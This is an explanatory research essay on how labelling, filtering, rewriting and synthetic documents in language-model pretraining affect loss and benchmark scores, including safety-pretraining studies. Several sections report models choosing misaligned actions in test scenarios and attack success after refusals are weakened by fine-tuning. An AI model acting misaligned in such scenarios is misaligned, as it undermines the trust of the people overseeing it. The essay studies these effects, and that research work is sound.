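However, every checkpoint of the labelled model includes a cooldown of 16 billion tokens without labels. The 16-billion-token checkpoint has therefore seen no labels, and its scores are identical to the standard model's. Half of the text had labels at 32 billion tokens, and 90% did by the end, so the labelled model's lead may have grown because the labelled share grew. The checkpoints also come from a single long run, which gives no reliable trend in token count, and Gao and colleagues report no perplexity for them.

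### What happens without the cooldown

A model trained only on labelled text, with no cooldown, averaged 50.3 when tested without labels, 5.4 points below the standard model. The standard model had already reached 50.9 after 32 billion tokens, so by this measure leaving out the cooldown did as much harm as skipping about four fifths of the training. Gao and colleagues give no perplexity for the labelled-text model, so its loss penalty is unknown.

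The effect varies widely between tests. The score on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, fell from 64.8 to 37.2. That drop and the one on the hard science questions account for about three quarters of the fall in the average. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 5.8 points.

Adding a small amount of unlabelled text reverses almost all of this. Mixing in 10% unlabelled documents throughout training gave an average of 56.4, and putting them at the end, as a cooldown, gave 56.7. Cooldowns of 20% and 30% gave 56.8 and 56.2. Gao and colleagues note that the best length may depend on the model's size, the token budget and the corpus, but that searching every combination would have taken too much compute. So it is an open question whether larger models need a longer or shorter cooldown.

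The cooldown trains the model to continue text without any label, including any harmful text left in the final 10% of the data. This is a drawback when the label is for safety, but not when the goal is better benchmark scores. A developer who wants the model to be safe by default would probably have to filter the cooldown text, which would bring back part of the filtering penalty, though on a tenth of the data.

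### How scores can rise while the loss does not fall

One possible reason for the mismatch is that perplexity averages over every token of a document, while a benchmark depends on a few tokens after a fairly short prompt. Some arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Let $w$ be the label "en.wikipedia.org" and $x$ an article from that site. A model that can predict text well given each label $c$, and that weighs the possible labels sensibly when none is present, gives the article the probability

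$$p(x) = \sum_c P(c)\,p(x \mid c) \;\ge\; P(w)\,p(x \mid w)$$

Taking logarithms,

$$-\ln p(x) \;\le\; -\ln p(x \mid w) - \ln P(w)$$

Wikipedia makes up 0.256% of the documents in the training corpus, so $-\ln P(w)$ is about 6 nats. Removing the label can therefore raise the total loss on an article by at most 6 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, that is 0.006 nats per token, which barely changes the perplexity. Over a 20-token question, the increase could be as much as 0.3 nats per token.

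The bound assumes the model can still work out what kind of text it is reading. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* tests this with artificial languages. Five either-or choices determine the grammar of each text, giving 32 possible grammars. The researchers trained small 12-layer models with labels that revealed none, one, three or all five choices, and hid the label on half of the training texts.

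When tested without labels, the models had practically the same loss, differing by at most 0.0005 nats at each of the five text positions the researchers measured. With labels at test time, the loss was much lower. But the models differed widely in another test, where they had to complete a text from its first few tokens. The table shows the share of completed texts that were grammatical.

| Choices the label revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
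|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The researchers explain this by splitting prediction into two steps: inferring the label from the text so far, and predicting the next token given that label. Training with labels makes the second step easier to learn but makes the model worse at the first. In their account, the two effects cancel in the average loss, so the harm appears only when the prompt is too short to reveal the grammar.

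This explanation seems incomplete. If the model fails to infer the grammar from five tokens, its loss at that position should be higher, and it isn't. Some of the collapse may come from the completion test, which uses prompts from a grammar that combines the rules of all 32 grammars and counts a text as correct only if every symbol fits. Either way, a loss penalty of zero does not rule out a serious failure on short inputs.

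Gao and colleagues suggest that labels raised scores in their experiments because the model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or because grouping documents may help it organise what it learns. Replacing each domain with a random string left the average score at 56.7, so the meaning of the words in the label can't be the cause. Labels that showed only the ending of the domain, such as "org", gave 56.2, so the model seems to need fairly fine groups.

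### Attempts to repeat the result

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They put the label before 90% of the documents and mixed these with the unlabelled 10% throughout training. They also ran the method of Gao and colleagues with its separate cooldown. They tested the models without labels and averaged the scores over nine benchmarks.

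| Label in training | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Web address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| Web domain, then cooldown | 46.2 | 46.7 |

The method of Gao and colleagues did not improve scores here when the prompt included worked examples, and slightly lowered them when it didn't. Fan and colleagues suggest that differences in data, model and testing software may be responsible. Labelling text with full web addresses raised scores by 1.1 points, but only with five worked examples before each question. This fits the result from the artificial languages, where labels helped only if the prompt was long enough to reveal the type of text.

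Perplexity on the training text also fell faster for the model trained with web addresses. That model had the address as context while it predicted the text, so the difference isn't a negative loss penalty. An address often ends in a short summary of the page, such as "wiki/Metadata", and the model can copy words from it.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested that explanation with the same kind of model. Labels containing only the last part of the web address lowered the training loss almost as fast as the full address, but raised the average score by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.0 for the full address. Among the labels that improved scores, the paper found no clear link between training loss and benchmark results, and only the web address visibly lowered the loss.

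*Beyond URLs* also suggests that more detailed labels work better, which is relevant to safety labels. The quality label that hadn't helped had only three values, from 3 to 5. Replacing it with the unrounded score, which has about 25 values, raised the average from 46.6 to 47.3. Replacing 576 combinations of topic and format with free descriptions raised it from 46.7 to 47.3. A "good" or "bad" label is coarser than any of these, so a developer who uses one should probably not count on the gains from web domains to offset a loss penalty.

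These gains are small enough to treat with caution. The same researchers put five new tokens, identical for every document, before the text. The average score over three runs was 47.1, which is 0.4 above standard training, even though these tokens carry no information about the document. The researchers think the model learned to use them as a place to register a document's quality. The result may also mean that a gain of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence that the model uses the information in a label.

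### Labels at 7.5 billion parameters and beyond

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model, about the size of Gao and colleagues' largest, on text labelled by quality. Another language model rated documents from 1 to 5, and each rating appeared before the text as a word from "low" to "high". As in the 124-million-parameter experiment, the model being trained learned to predict the labels along with the text. In the main runs, only mathematics and code documents, about 22% of the training tokens, had labels.

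Trained from scratch on about 106 billion tokens, the labelled model averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for standard training. This is a far larger gain than any with web domains, but the labelled model had a label in front of each test question. For a second model, which had already trained on 95 billion unlabelled tokens before the labels began, the researchers also tested without one:

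| Label at test time | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 46.8 |
| Labelled model, no label | 46.8 |
| Labelled model, "low" | 46.6 |
| Labelled model, "medium-high" | 53.1 |
| Labelled model, "high" | 51.7 |

Without a label, the model scored the same as the standard one, so labelling did not measurably lower benchmark scores at this size. The model needed no cooldown, probably because most of its training text had no labels. It outperformed the standard model only when given the right label at test time. Cui and colleagues compare the models by benchmark score and compute, not by loss, so a penalty of a few hundredths of a nat could easily have gone undetected.

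One check shows how a label can change a measurement without changing the model's ability. On a set of short programming problems, the labelled model solved 49.6% without a label and 21.8% with the label "high". The label made it choose longer, more professional function names, and in 58% of its attempts the name didn't match the one the tests call. When the researchers supplied the first line of the function, the model solved 52.1% without the label and 59.4% with it. A label would similarly raise the loss measured on text in a style it discourages.

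They also compared labelling with filtering by continuing to train the 7.5-billion-parameter model on labelled mathematics documents, using either the top-rated level alone, the top two levels or the top three. Including the lower levels gave better scores at the same compute. With only the top level, scores got worse beyond about $10^{21}$ FLOPs, which the researchers attribute to overfitting once the model had exhausted the small set of documents. As with the filtered 124-million-parameter models, the result favours labels mainly when a developer has no fresh text.

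Developers have also used labels at larger scales, though with less to compare against. Google's PaLM 2 (2023) had control tokens for toxicity. According to *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open training corpus, Google identified toxic text with the Perspective API but did not disclose whether it scored sentences or documents, or what threshold it used. Google also gave too little detail about the control tokens for others to repeat the method at smaller sizes and measure its penalty.

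*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a more recent example, an open model that uses 11 billion of its parameters at a time. Its developers put a readable label before each training example, giving the type of content, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was trained to predict both the label and the text. After that, it still read the label but was trained to predict only the text. The developers reasoned that the model had by then learned to use the label, so training could concentrate on the text. This combines the approach of Korbak and colleagues with that of Gao and colleagues, with more than twenty times as many training tokens as any model in this section's tables. The report's description of the labels doesn't compare the model with one trained without them, so it gives no loss penalty at that scale.

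## What have safety-pretraining studies at 1.7 to 6.9 billion parameters reported?

Safety researchers trained some of the largest models that have been pretrained on deliberately altered data. They mostly tested these models on benchmarks and did not report loss, so their results show roughly whether a model stays useful but give only indirect evidence of the loss penalty.

Four groups pretrained models from scratch. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, removed, rewrote and tagged harmful web text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological weapons. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed text about AI systems or added more of it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological,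 radiological and nuclear weapons. A fifth study, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), added text after ordinary pretraining.

| Study | Parameters | Tokens | Standard model for comparison | Loss or perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 600 billion scored for harm | Same model on raw web text | Not reported |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion per model | Unfiltered model, same token budget | Not reported |
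| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion per model | Unfiltered model from O'Brien's study, with a new final stage | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium", not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unfiltered model, same number of examples | Perplexity, relative to the standard model |
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini, not disclosed | 340 million added | Same model without the added text | Not reported |

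### Filtering, rewriting and tagging at 1.7 billion parameters

Maini and colleagues gave each document a harm score from 0 to 5, the higher of two classifiers' scores. Taking the higher score catches more harmful text but also flags some harmless documents. They trained one model on all the raw data and another only on documents that scored 0, which is document filtering with a strict threshold.

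For a third model, they had an 8-billion-parameter language model rewrite documents scoring 1 to 3 in a more careful, educational style. For example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. For a fourth model, they also turned documents scoring 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and into articles explaining why such requests are wrong.

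The table gives their benchmark scores in percent, with the score that random guessing would earn.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Raw data | Score 0 only | Plus rewriting | Plus refusals and moral education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (science) | 25 | 45.1 | 46.4 | 46.9 | 45.8 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 25 | 76.0 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 20.9 | 20.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
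| OpenBookQA (science) | 25 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50 | 77.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 50 | 57.5 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 60.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25 | 27.4 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
| Average | | 42.8 | 42.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |

Filtering alone changed the average by 0.1 points. By the same estimate as for the labelled models, the choice of questions adds an error of about 0.3 points to such differences, so only the gain from rewriting is even slightly distinguishable from that error.

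The average is also less informative than it looks, because a third of the benchmarks could hardly have shown a modest loss of ability. All four models score at the level of guessing on CommonsenseQA, within 4 points of guessing on MMLU, and close to zero on GSM8K. The test format may partly explain the low scores, since Gao and colleagues' standard model of about the same size scored 64.8 on CommonsenseQA with five worked examples.

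TriviaQA has no answer options to guess from, so it is probably the best test of factual knowledge here. Filtering lowered the TriviaQA score by 0.6 points, and filtering plus rewriting lowered it by 2.2, although Maini and colleagues argue that rewriting preserves facts that filtering would lose. A small language model may drop details when it rewrites. For example, the opening of the rewritten lynching page leaves out the town and the year.

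The clearest harm from filtering was to safety. Maini and colleagues trained each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on arithmetic problems, which tends to weaken refusals. They then measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. Training only on the safest subset raised attack success from 38.8% to 43.8%. Rewriting lowered it to 33.6%, refusals to 25.1% and moral education to 20.0%. Maini and colleagues think a model that never sees unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

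O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this explanation holds for tendencies such as toxicity, but not for precise knowledge that appears in only a small part of the training data. If they are right, a developer who accepts a loss penalty to filter out weapons knowledge could get a safer model, but accepting the same penalty to filter out toxic text might not improve safety.

Maini and colleagues' last intervention was a form of conditional training. They inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in unsafe passages only, with the tags making up 5% of the sequence length. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure discards the half of the candidate continuations that the model is most likely to follow with the tag.

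In their abstract, Maini and colleagues report that attack success fell to 8.4% without any loss of performance. Only the tagged models reached about 8%, however, and the benchmark table doesn't include them. The lowest attack success rate among the models with benchmark scores was 20.0%. The table therefore doesn't show how tagging, the most effective step, affected capability.

If the model is trained to predict the tags, it should give them about 5% of its probability at each position in a passage it identifies as unsafe. Ordinary words would then share the other 95%, raising the loss on untagged unsafe text by $-\ln 0.95 = 0.05$ nats per token. On text that the model assigns a 10% chance of being unsafe, the tag would get 0.5% of the probability, raising the loss by 0.005 nats. The penalty on retained text should therefore be tiny as long as the model can distinguish safe text from unsafe.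 Maini and colleagues also tried tagging 3% and 10% of positions, but they chose 5% because it gave the lowest attack success, not because of its effect on capability.

### Removing 8% of documents at 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues trained models about four times as large. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, including scientific papers and instructions, in a final stage called annealing or midtraining.

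A language model extracted technical terms from thousands of biology papers to identify text related to biological weapons. The strong filter drops every document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing. The weak filter passes those documents to a small classifier, which keeps many of them, so the filter removed 4.96% of documents in annealing. An "extra weak" version with a much higher classifier threshold removed only 0.94% in pretraining and 2.02% in annealing.

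The most compute-intensive version of the filtering, including the language models that produced the filter's training examples, used 0.83% as much compute as training the model. For the 124-million-parameter models of Korbak and colleagues, scoring the data would have added about a third to the training compute.

The filtered models made slightly more than one pass over their data to reach the same 550 billion tokens, so they trained on some text twice. This repetition can explain only a tiny loss penalty. If the repeated text had no training value, the model would effectively have trained on 8.4% fewer tokens. Using the slope measured for Gao and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model, which had a similar number of tokens per parameter, the loss would rise by $0.057 \times \ln(1/0.916) = 0.005$ nats. Any larger penalty would have to come from losing the content of the removed documents.

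| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Extra weak | Extra weak | 44.1 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 55.3 | 55.8 |
| Weak | Weak | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 57.4 |
| Weak | Strong | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.2 |
| Strong | Weak | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

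Three of the five filtered models beat the standard model on average, and O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering did not noticeably harm abilities outside biology. Filtering had a much larger effect on its target, weapons-related biology. The strong filter lowered accuracy on questions about that subject, averaged over two test formats, from 39.7% to 29.9%. Guessing gives about 25%.

The apparent gains come almost entirely from LAMBADA. The highest average is 1.8 points above the standard model's, and a 7-point lead on LAMBADA accounts for 1.7 of those points. Without LAMBADA, the six averages lie between 58.3 and 59.2, and the standard model's is 59.0.

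Every filter lowered MMLU accuracy, by 1.7 to 1.8 points when the annealing filter was strong and by 0.1 to 1.0 points otherwise. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the choice of questions can't easily explain a 1.7-point drop. The four topics that O'Brien and colleagues treat as biology make up about 5% of the questions. If the whole drop came from them, accuracy on those topics would have to fall by 34 points, to around or below guessing. Some of the drop therefore probably comes from other subjects, perhaps medical ones such as anatomy and nutrition. The strong annealing filter removes many scientific papers without replacing them, while the weak one puts approved scientific documents back, which is consistent with the larger drop under the strong filter.

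EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page on Hugging Face that accompanies the standard model, also lists scores from before annealing. At that point, the only difference between the models was the filter on ordinary web text:

| Filter in pretraining | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 79.1 | 63.0 | 56.1 | 60.2 |
| Weak | 41.0 | 78.8 | 60.6 | 55.5 | 59.0 |
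| Strong | 43.5 | 79.3 | 60.8 | 56.5 | 60.0 |

Both filtered models scored more than 2 points lower on LAMBADA, which could reflect a real loss penalty. Welbl and colleagues' mildest filter lowered the LAMBADA score by a similar 1.6 points and raised loss on ordinary text by 0.03 to 0.06 nats.

The weak filter did worse than the strong one on all four benchmarks, although it keeps more text. Filtering can't easily explain that ordering, so the gaps between these two models, including 2.4 points on MMLU, are probably mostly noise. That makes a 2-point drop on LAMBADA only weak evidence of a penalty. Annealing cut the standard model's LAMBADA score from 63.0 to 47.1, a far bigger change than any filter made.

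### Removing text about AI, and adding more of it

Tice and colleagues used the same model size and the same token budget to test whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. Their filter flagged documents that mention AI companies, technical AI terms or fictional villains such as HAL 9000, and documents that combine a word like "robot" with a negative word. It flagged 9.30% of pretraining data and 7.88% of midtraining data. They replaced the removed documents with random repeats of the remaining ones, so the filtered model's 500-billion-token pretraining run contained 453.5 billion tokens of unrepeated text.

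Other models were trained on all the text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well ("aligned") or badly ("misaligned"). These documents made up about 1% of the tokens. Some models were trained on them throughout, others only in midtraining, and a third group in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens after midtraining. Half of that stage was synthetic documents and half was repeated earlier text.

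The table gives each model's scores, in percent, after instruction training. IFEval tests instruction following, PopQA tests factual recall, and CUTE tests knowledge of spelling.

| Change to the data | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | PopQA | CUTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 62 | 11 | 33 | 49 |
| Filtered | 53 | 83 | 35 | 65 | 61 | 10 | 28 | 48 |
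| Aligned text, throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 62 | 10 | 31 | 45 |
| Aligned text, midtraining | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 62 | 11 | 32 | 47 |
| Aligned text, extra stage | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 61 | 10 | 32 | 47 |
| Filtered, aligned text throughout | 53 | 84 | 24 | 66 | 59 | 11 | 30 | 47 |
| Filtered, aligned text in midtraining | 52 | 79 | 34 | 69 | 64 | 9 | 32 | 48 |
| Filtered, aligned text in extra stage | 52 | 79 | 36 | 64 | 63 | 9 | 31 | 48 |
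| Misaligned text, throughout | 51 | 80 | 37 | 54 | 65 | 9 | 26 | 46 |
| Misaligned text, midtraining | 53 | 84 | 36 | 58 | 62 | 10 | 32 | 48 |
| Misaligned text, extra stage | 52 | 85 | 38 | 63 | 62 | 10 | 32 | 49 |

Only the second row measures filtering alone. Its average is about 1.4 points below the standard model's before rounding, and half of that gap comes from spelling. There is no obvious reason for removing text about AI to hurt spelling, so that drop is probably noise too. This filter and O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter each removed 8% to 9% of documents at 6.9 billion parameters and lowered the average by about a point or less once the oddest benchmark is excluded.

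Adding text seems to lower the average score more than removing it. Tice and colleagues report a largest drop of 4 points, which is the difference between rounded averages, but averaging the seven listed scores gives a drop of 4.6. Most of that drop comes from ARC Easy and PIQA, which each fell by 11 points.

A true loss penalty on ordinary text is an unlikely cause, because the synthetic documents were added to the ordinary text without replacing any of it. Tice and colleagues suggest that the original web corpus was tuned to do well on several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower the scores. They also mention that the models with added text throughout training were trained on their data in a different order.

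The models with the extra stage give a rough idea of the noise. The standard model and the one with aligned text in the extra stage differ in only 1 billion of the about 550 billion tokens they trained on before instruction training, yet the second scores 6 points lower on MMLU. The same stage with misaligned text lowered MMLU by 1 point, and so did the same aligned text after filtered training. Nothing in the data explains why the first drop is so much larger. PIQA scores range from 54 to 69 across the table, although guessing would score about 50.

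Tice and colleagues could not repeat training with different random seeds because one run takes about 20,000 GPU hours and costs roughly $35,000. They regard the capability drops as minor, and the improvement in behavior was large. Before instruction training, the model trained with aligned text throughout chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for the standard model and 31% for the filtered one.

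OpenAI tried the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model it released in 2025. After ordinary pretraining, OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens about aligned AI and another on the same amount about misaligned AI, while a third skipped this step. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

OpenAI reports that the three models' scores did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, or on programming contest problems. It does not publish the scores for either test or the models' language-modeling loss. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so one model's score has a standard error of about 3 points, and a gap of several points could be statistically insignificant. A large drop in capability would also be surprising from so little added text.

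### Perplexity without a scale

Of these groups, only Chen and colleagues measured perplexity on retained text, both prose and code. Unlike the others, they drew the filtered data from a larger pool, so the filtered and standard models read the same number of examples without repeating any. Their result therefore applies to a developer with plenty of spare text. The number of tokens may still differ between the models if the filter tends to remove long documents.

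They report perplexity as a score in plots, where 1 means no change:

$$s = 2 - \frac{P_{\text{filtered}}}{P_{\text{standard}}}$$

$P$ is the perplexity, so the loss penalty is $\ln(2 - s)$ nats. A score of 0.99 means a penalty of 0.01 nats, and 0.97 means 0.03 nats.

For multiple-choice tests, the score is the filtered model's lead over guessing divided by the standard model's lead over guessing. On WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, the standard model's accuracy was 33.7% and the filtered model's was 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. Guessing gives 25%, so the score is 5.8/8.7, or 0.67.

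The two kinds of score are plotted on the same axes but mean very different things. A gap of 0.03 nats, equivalent to 22% of the training compute in the earlier invented example, would appear on Chen and colleagues' plots as 0.97, which looks like almost no change next to 0.67.

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics or MMLU, including its chemistry and biology questions, at the threshold they chose. Across other thresholds, only mathematics gave mixed results, with some filters lowering the score and others raising it. When comparing filters, they also found that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the filters' target. Rathi and Radford, and Shilov and colleagues, saw similar harm to related subjects in much smaller models.

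This is encouraging evidence that a targeted filter can have a loss penalty close to zero. But without a parameter count, a token count or the share of data removed, the result can't be placed on a curve of penalty against scale.

### What a flat benchmark average can hide

A flat average could mean that the loss penalty is zero or that the benchmarks are too noisy to reveal it. Gao and colleagues' standard 1.6-billion-parameter model gained only 1.0 point on average from 50% more tokens. This suggests that a model trained on a third fewer tokens would score only about 1 point lower, so a loss penalty of roughly that size could go unnoticed.

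The benchmark averages of O'Brien and colleagues' six finished models have a standard deviation of 0.9 points. If that spread were all noise, two models would have to differ by about 2.6 points for the gap to be detectable at two standard deviations. By the same conversion, a gap that size corresponds to losing almost two thirds of the training tokens. Leaving out LAMBADA cuts the standard deviation to 0.35 points and the smallest detectable gap to about 1 point, which still corresponds to losing a third of the tokens.

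These figures are crude, since the benchmarks and model sizes differ and some of the spread may come from the filters. But they are far larger than the penalties that studies of loss have found for light filtering, such as the 1% that Roland and colleagues measured at 800 million parameters. A penalty of 10% of compute at 6.9 billion parameters would almost certainly be undetectable in these scores. Benchmark scores can also rise while perplexity gets slightly worse, as the labelling experiments showed, so even a precise average score would not determine the loss penalty.

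Measuring loss directly would take much less compute than repeating runs to reduce the noise. O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, including the pre-annealing versions of the standard model and three filtered ones, each with 101 checkpoints from that stage. Anyone could run them on held-out web text, with and without biology, and calculate the loss penalty at 6.9 billion parameters without training anything.

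## Why might the penalty shrink or grow with scale?

Benchmark scores at 6.9 billion parameters are too noisy to show a modest loss penalty, and few groups have measured loss directly at more than one size. Another way to predict the penalty in larger models is to consider its causes. Loss falls with compute along a fairly regular curve, and each kind of damage from an intervention changes that curve differently.

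### A power law with a floor

For compute-optimal models, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues reduces to a simpler one:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-a}$$

$C$ is training compute, $E$ is the loss that remains at any scale, and $A$ is a different constant from the one in the two-variable formula. The exponents for parameters and tokens combine into $a = \alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ because the best model size grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and the best token count as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$, so the parameter term and the token term fall at the same rate. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) attributes $E$ to the unpredictability of language, since the preceding words rarely determine the next one. The rest, $A\,C^{-a}$, is the reducible loss.

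If $E = 1.8$, $A = 1$ and $a = 0.3$, a standard model has a loss of 2.8 at one unit of compute and 1.926 at 1,000 units. In compute-optimal training, a thousandfold rise in compute means roughly 32 times as many parameters and 32 times as many tokens, about the range that Rathi and Radford covered.

Suppose an intervention wastes a share $s$ of the compute, so that the model learns only as much as a standard model trained with $(1-s)C$. The gap in nats is

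$$A\,C^{-a}\left[(1-s)^{-a} - 1\right]$$

The bracketed term does not depend on scale, so the gap shrinks in proportion to the reducible loss. The compute-equivalent penalty is $s$ at every scale by construction.

Now suppose the intervention raises the floor by $\delta$ nats instead. The gap is always $\delta$. To find the compute-equivalent penalty, set the standard model's loss at compute $C'$ equal to the affected model's loss at $C$ and solve for the ratio:

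$$1 - \frac{C'}{C} = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\delta\,C^{a}}{A}\right)^{-1/a}$$

This penalty grows with $C$, because the same $\delta$ is a larger and larger part of the loss that compute can still remove.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Gap, 10% waste | Compute penalty, 10% waste | Gap, floor of 0.01 | Compute penalty, floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 10% | 0.010 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.126 | 0.004 | 10% | 0.010 | 22% |
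| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.0005 | 10% | 0.010 | 80% |

In the smallest model, the waste looks three times as bad as the higher floor, but at 1,000 units it looks less than half as bad as the floor. An experiment at one size therefore can't show which kind of damage matters for a large model.

A higher floor also means that the affected model's loss can never get below 1.81, which a standard model reaches with about 4.6 million units of compute. No amount of extra training lets the affected model match a standard model trained with more compute than that.

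Real interventions probably both waste some compute and raise the loss floor. With 10% waste and a floor of 0.01 nats, the gap falls from 0.042 to 0.014 nats over the thousandfold range, while the compute-equivalent penalty rises from 13% to 30%. The penalty for the same models therefore appears to shrink with scale if reported in nats and to grow if reported in compute.

An intervention could also flatten the loss curve. If $a$ drops from 0.30 to 0.29 and nothing else changes, the gap is zero at one unit of compute, 0.009 nats at 1,000 and 0.002 at a million. The compute-equivalent penalty rises from zero to 21% and then 37%. At 1,000 units, the effect is nearly the same as raising the loss floor by 0.01 nats, and distinguishing the two would require much larger models.

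### Fewer tokens to learn from

In the waste case, masked tokens, labels and documents removed without replacement reduce the text a model learns from, usually by the same share at every scale. For small shares, such as 5%, losing tokens raises the loss about as much as losing the same share of compute, even though the model keeps its size. This is because at the compute-optimal mix, 1% more tokens and 1% more parameters lower the loss equally. If they didn't, the developer would do better to shift compute from one to the other.

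The gap in nats should be even smaller for models trained on far more tokens than is compute-optimal, as many commercial models are, because the loss term that depends on token count has already shrunk.

Training standard models that skip the same share of tokens at random, at each size, would test whether the penalty comes only from the lost volume of text. If the filtered model matches the randomly skipped one on retained text, the lost volume explains the whole penalty. If it does worse, the content of the missing text matters too.

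### Repeated data

When a filter removes part of a limited corpus, the developer has to repeat what is left. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of repetition in training runs of up to 900 billion tokens, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For a fixed compute budget, up to four passes over the same data gave almost the same loss as fresh text. Additional passes helped progressively less.

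They turned this into a formula for effective tokens, which replaces the token count in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

$$\hat{D} = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

$U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $R$ is the number of extra passes after the first, and $R^{*}$ is a fitted constant that controls how fast repeats lose their value. With $R^{*} = 15$, chosen here as a round number, four passes are worth about 3.7 passes of fresh text, so the model effectively loses 7% of its tokens. The total can never exceed 16 passes' worth, however many passes the model makes. If a filter keeps the same share of the corpus at every scale, the number of passes and the share lost both stay the same. Under this formula, repetition therefore belongs to the waste case, and its gap in nats should shrink with scale.

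Lovelace and colleagues found a problem with it. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, with up to 16 passes. The effective-token formula gave losses that were too low after many passes, and the error was larger for models that were big relative to their data. They keep the full count of repeated tokens and add a separate penalty for overfitting, which in its simplest form is

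$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $P$ is a constant. Even this version, with one fitted constant, matched the data, including the data published by Muennighoff and colleagues, much better than the older formula did.

The two formulas imply different scaling trends. If parameters ($N$) and distinct tokens ($U$) grow together and the number of passes stays fixed, then $N/U$ is constant and the overfitting term raises the loss floor by the same number of nats at every scale, so the compute-equivalent penalty grows. If the supply of text is fixed while the model grows, the term rises in proportion to the parameters, so the gap in nats grows too.

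Both formulas still predict that a few passes do little harm. In a test with 500 million distinct tokens and $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, a 2.2-billion-parameter model making three passes reached a perplexity of 17.73. A 700-million-parameter model making ten passes, which would be the best choice if repeated text were as useful as new text, reached 20.44, a loss 0.14 nats higher.

The overfitting term can also be used to compare the filtering studies. The 124-million-parameter filtered models of Korbak and colleagues made two to four passes over 0.8 to 1.7 billion distinct tokens, while the 6.9-billion-parameter models of O'Brien and colleagues repeated only about 9% of their tokens. If $P$ were the same for both, the overfitting term would be between 60 and 350 times smaller in the larger models. $P$ probably differs, since it depends on training settings. Lovelace and colleagues cut it by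 about 70% by using much stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small. But the difference in the overfitting term is big enough that a repetition penalty measured in the small models is weak evidence about the penalty in the large ones.

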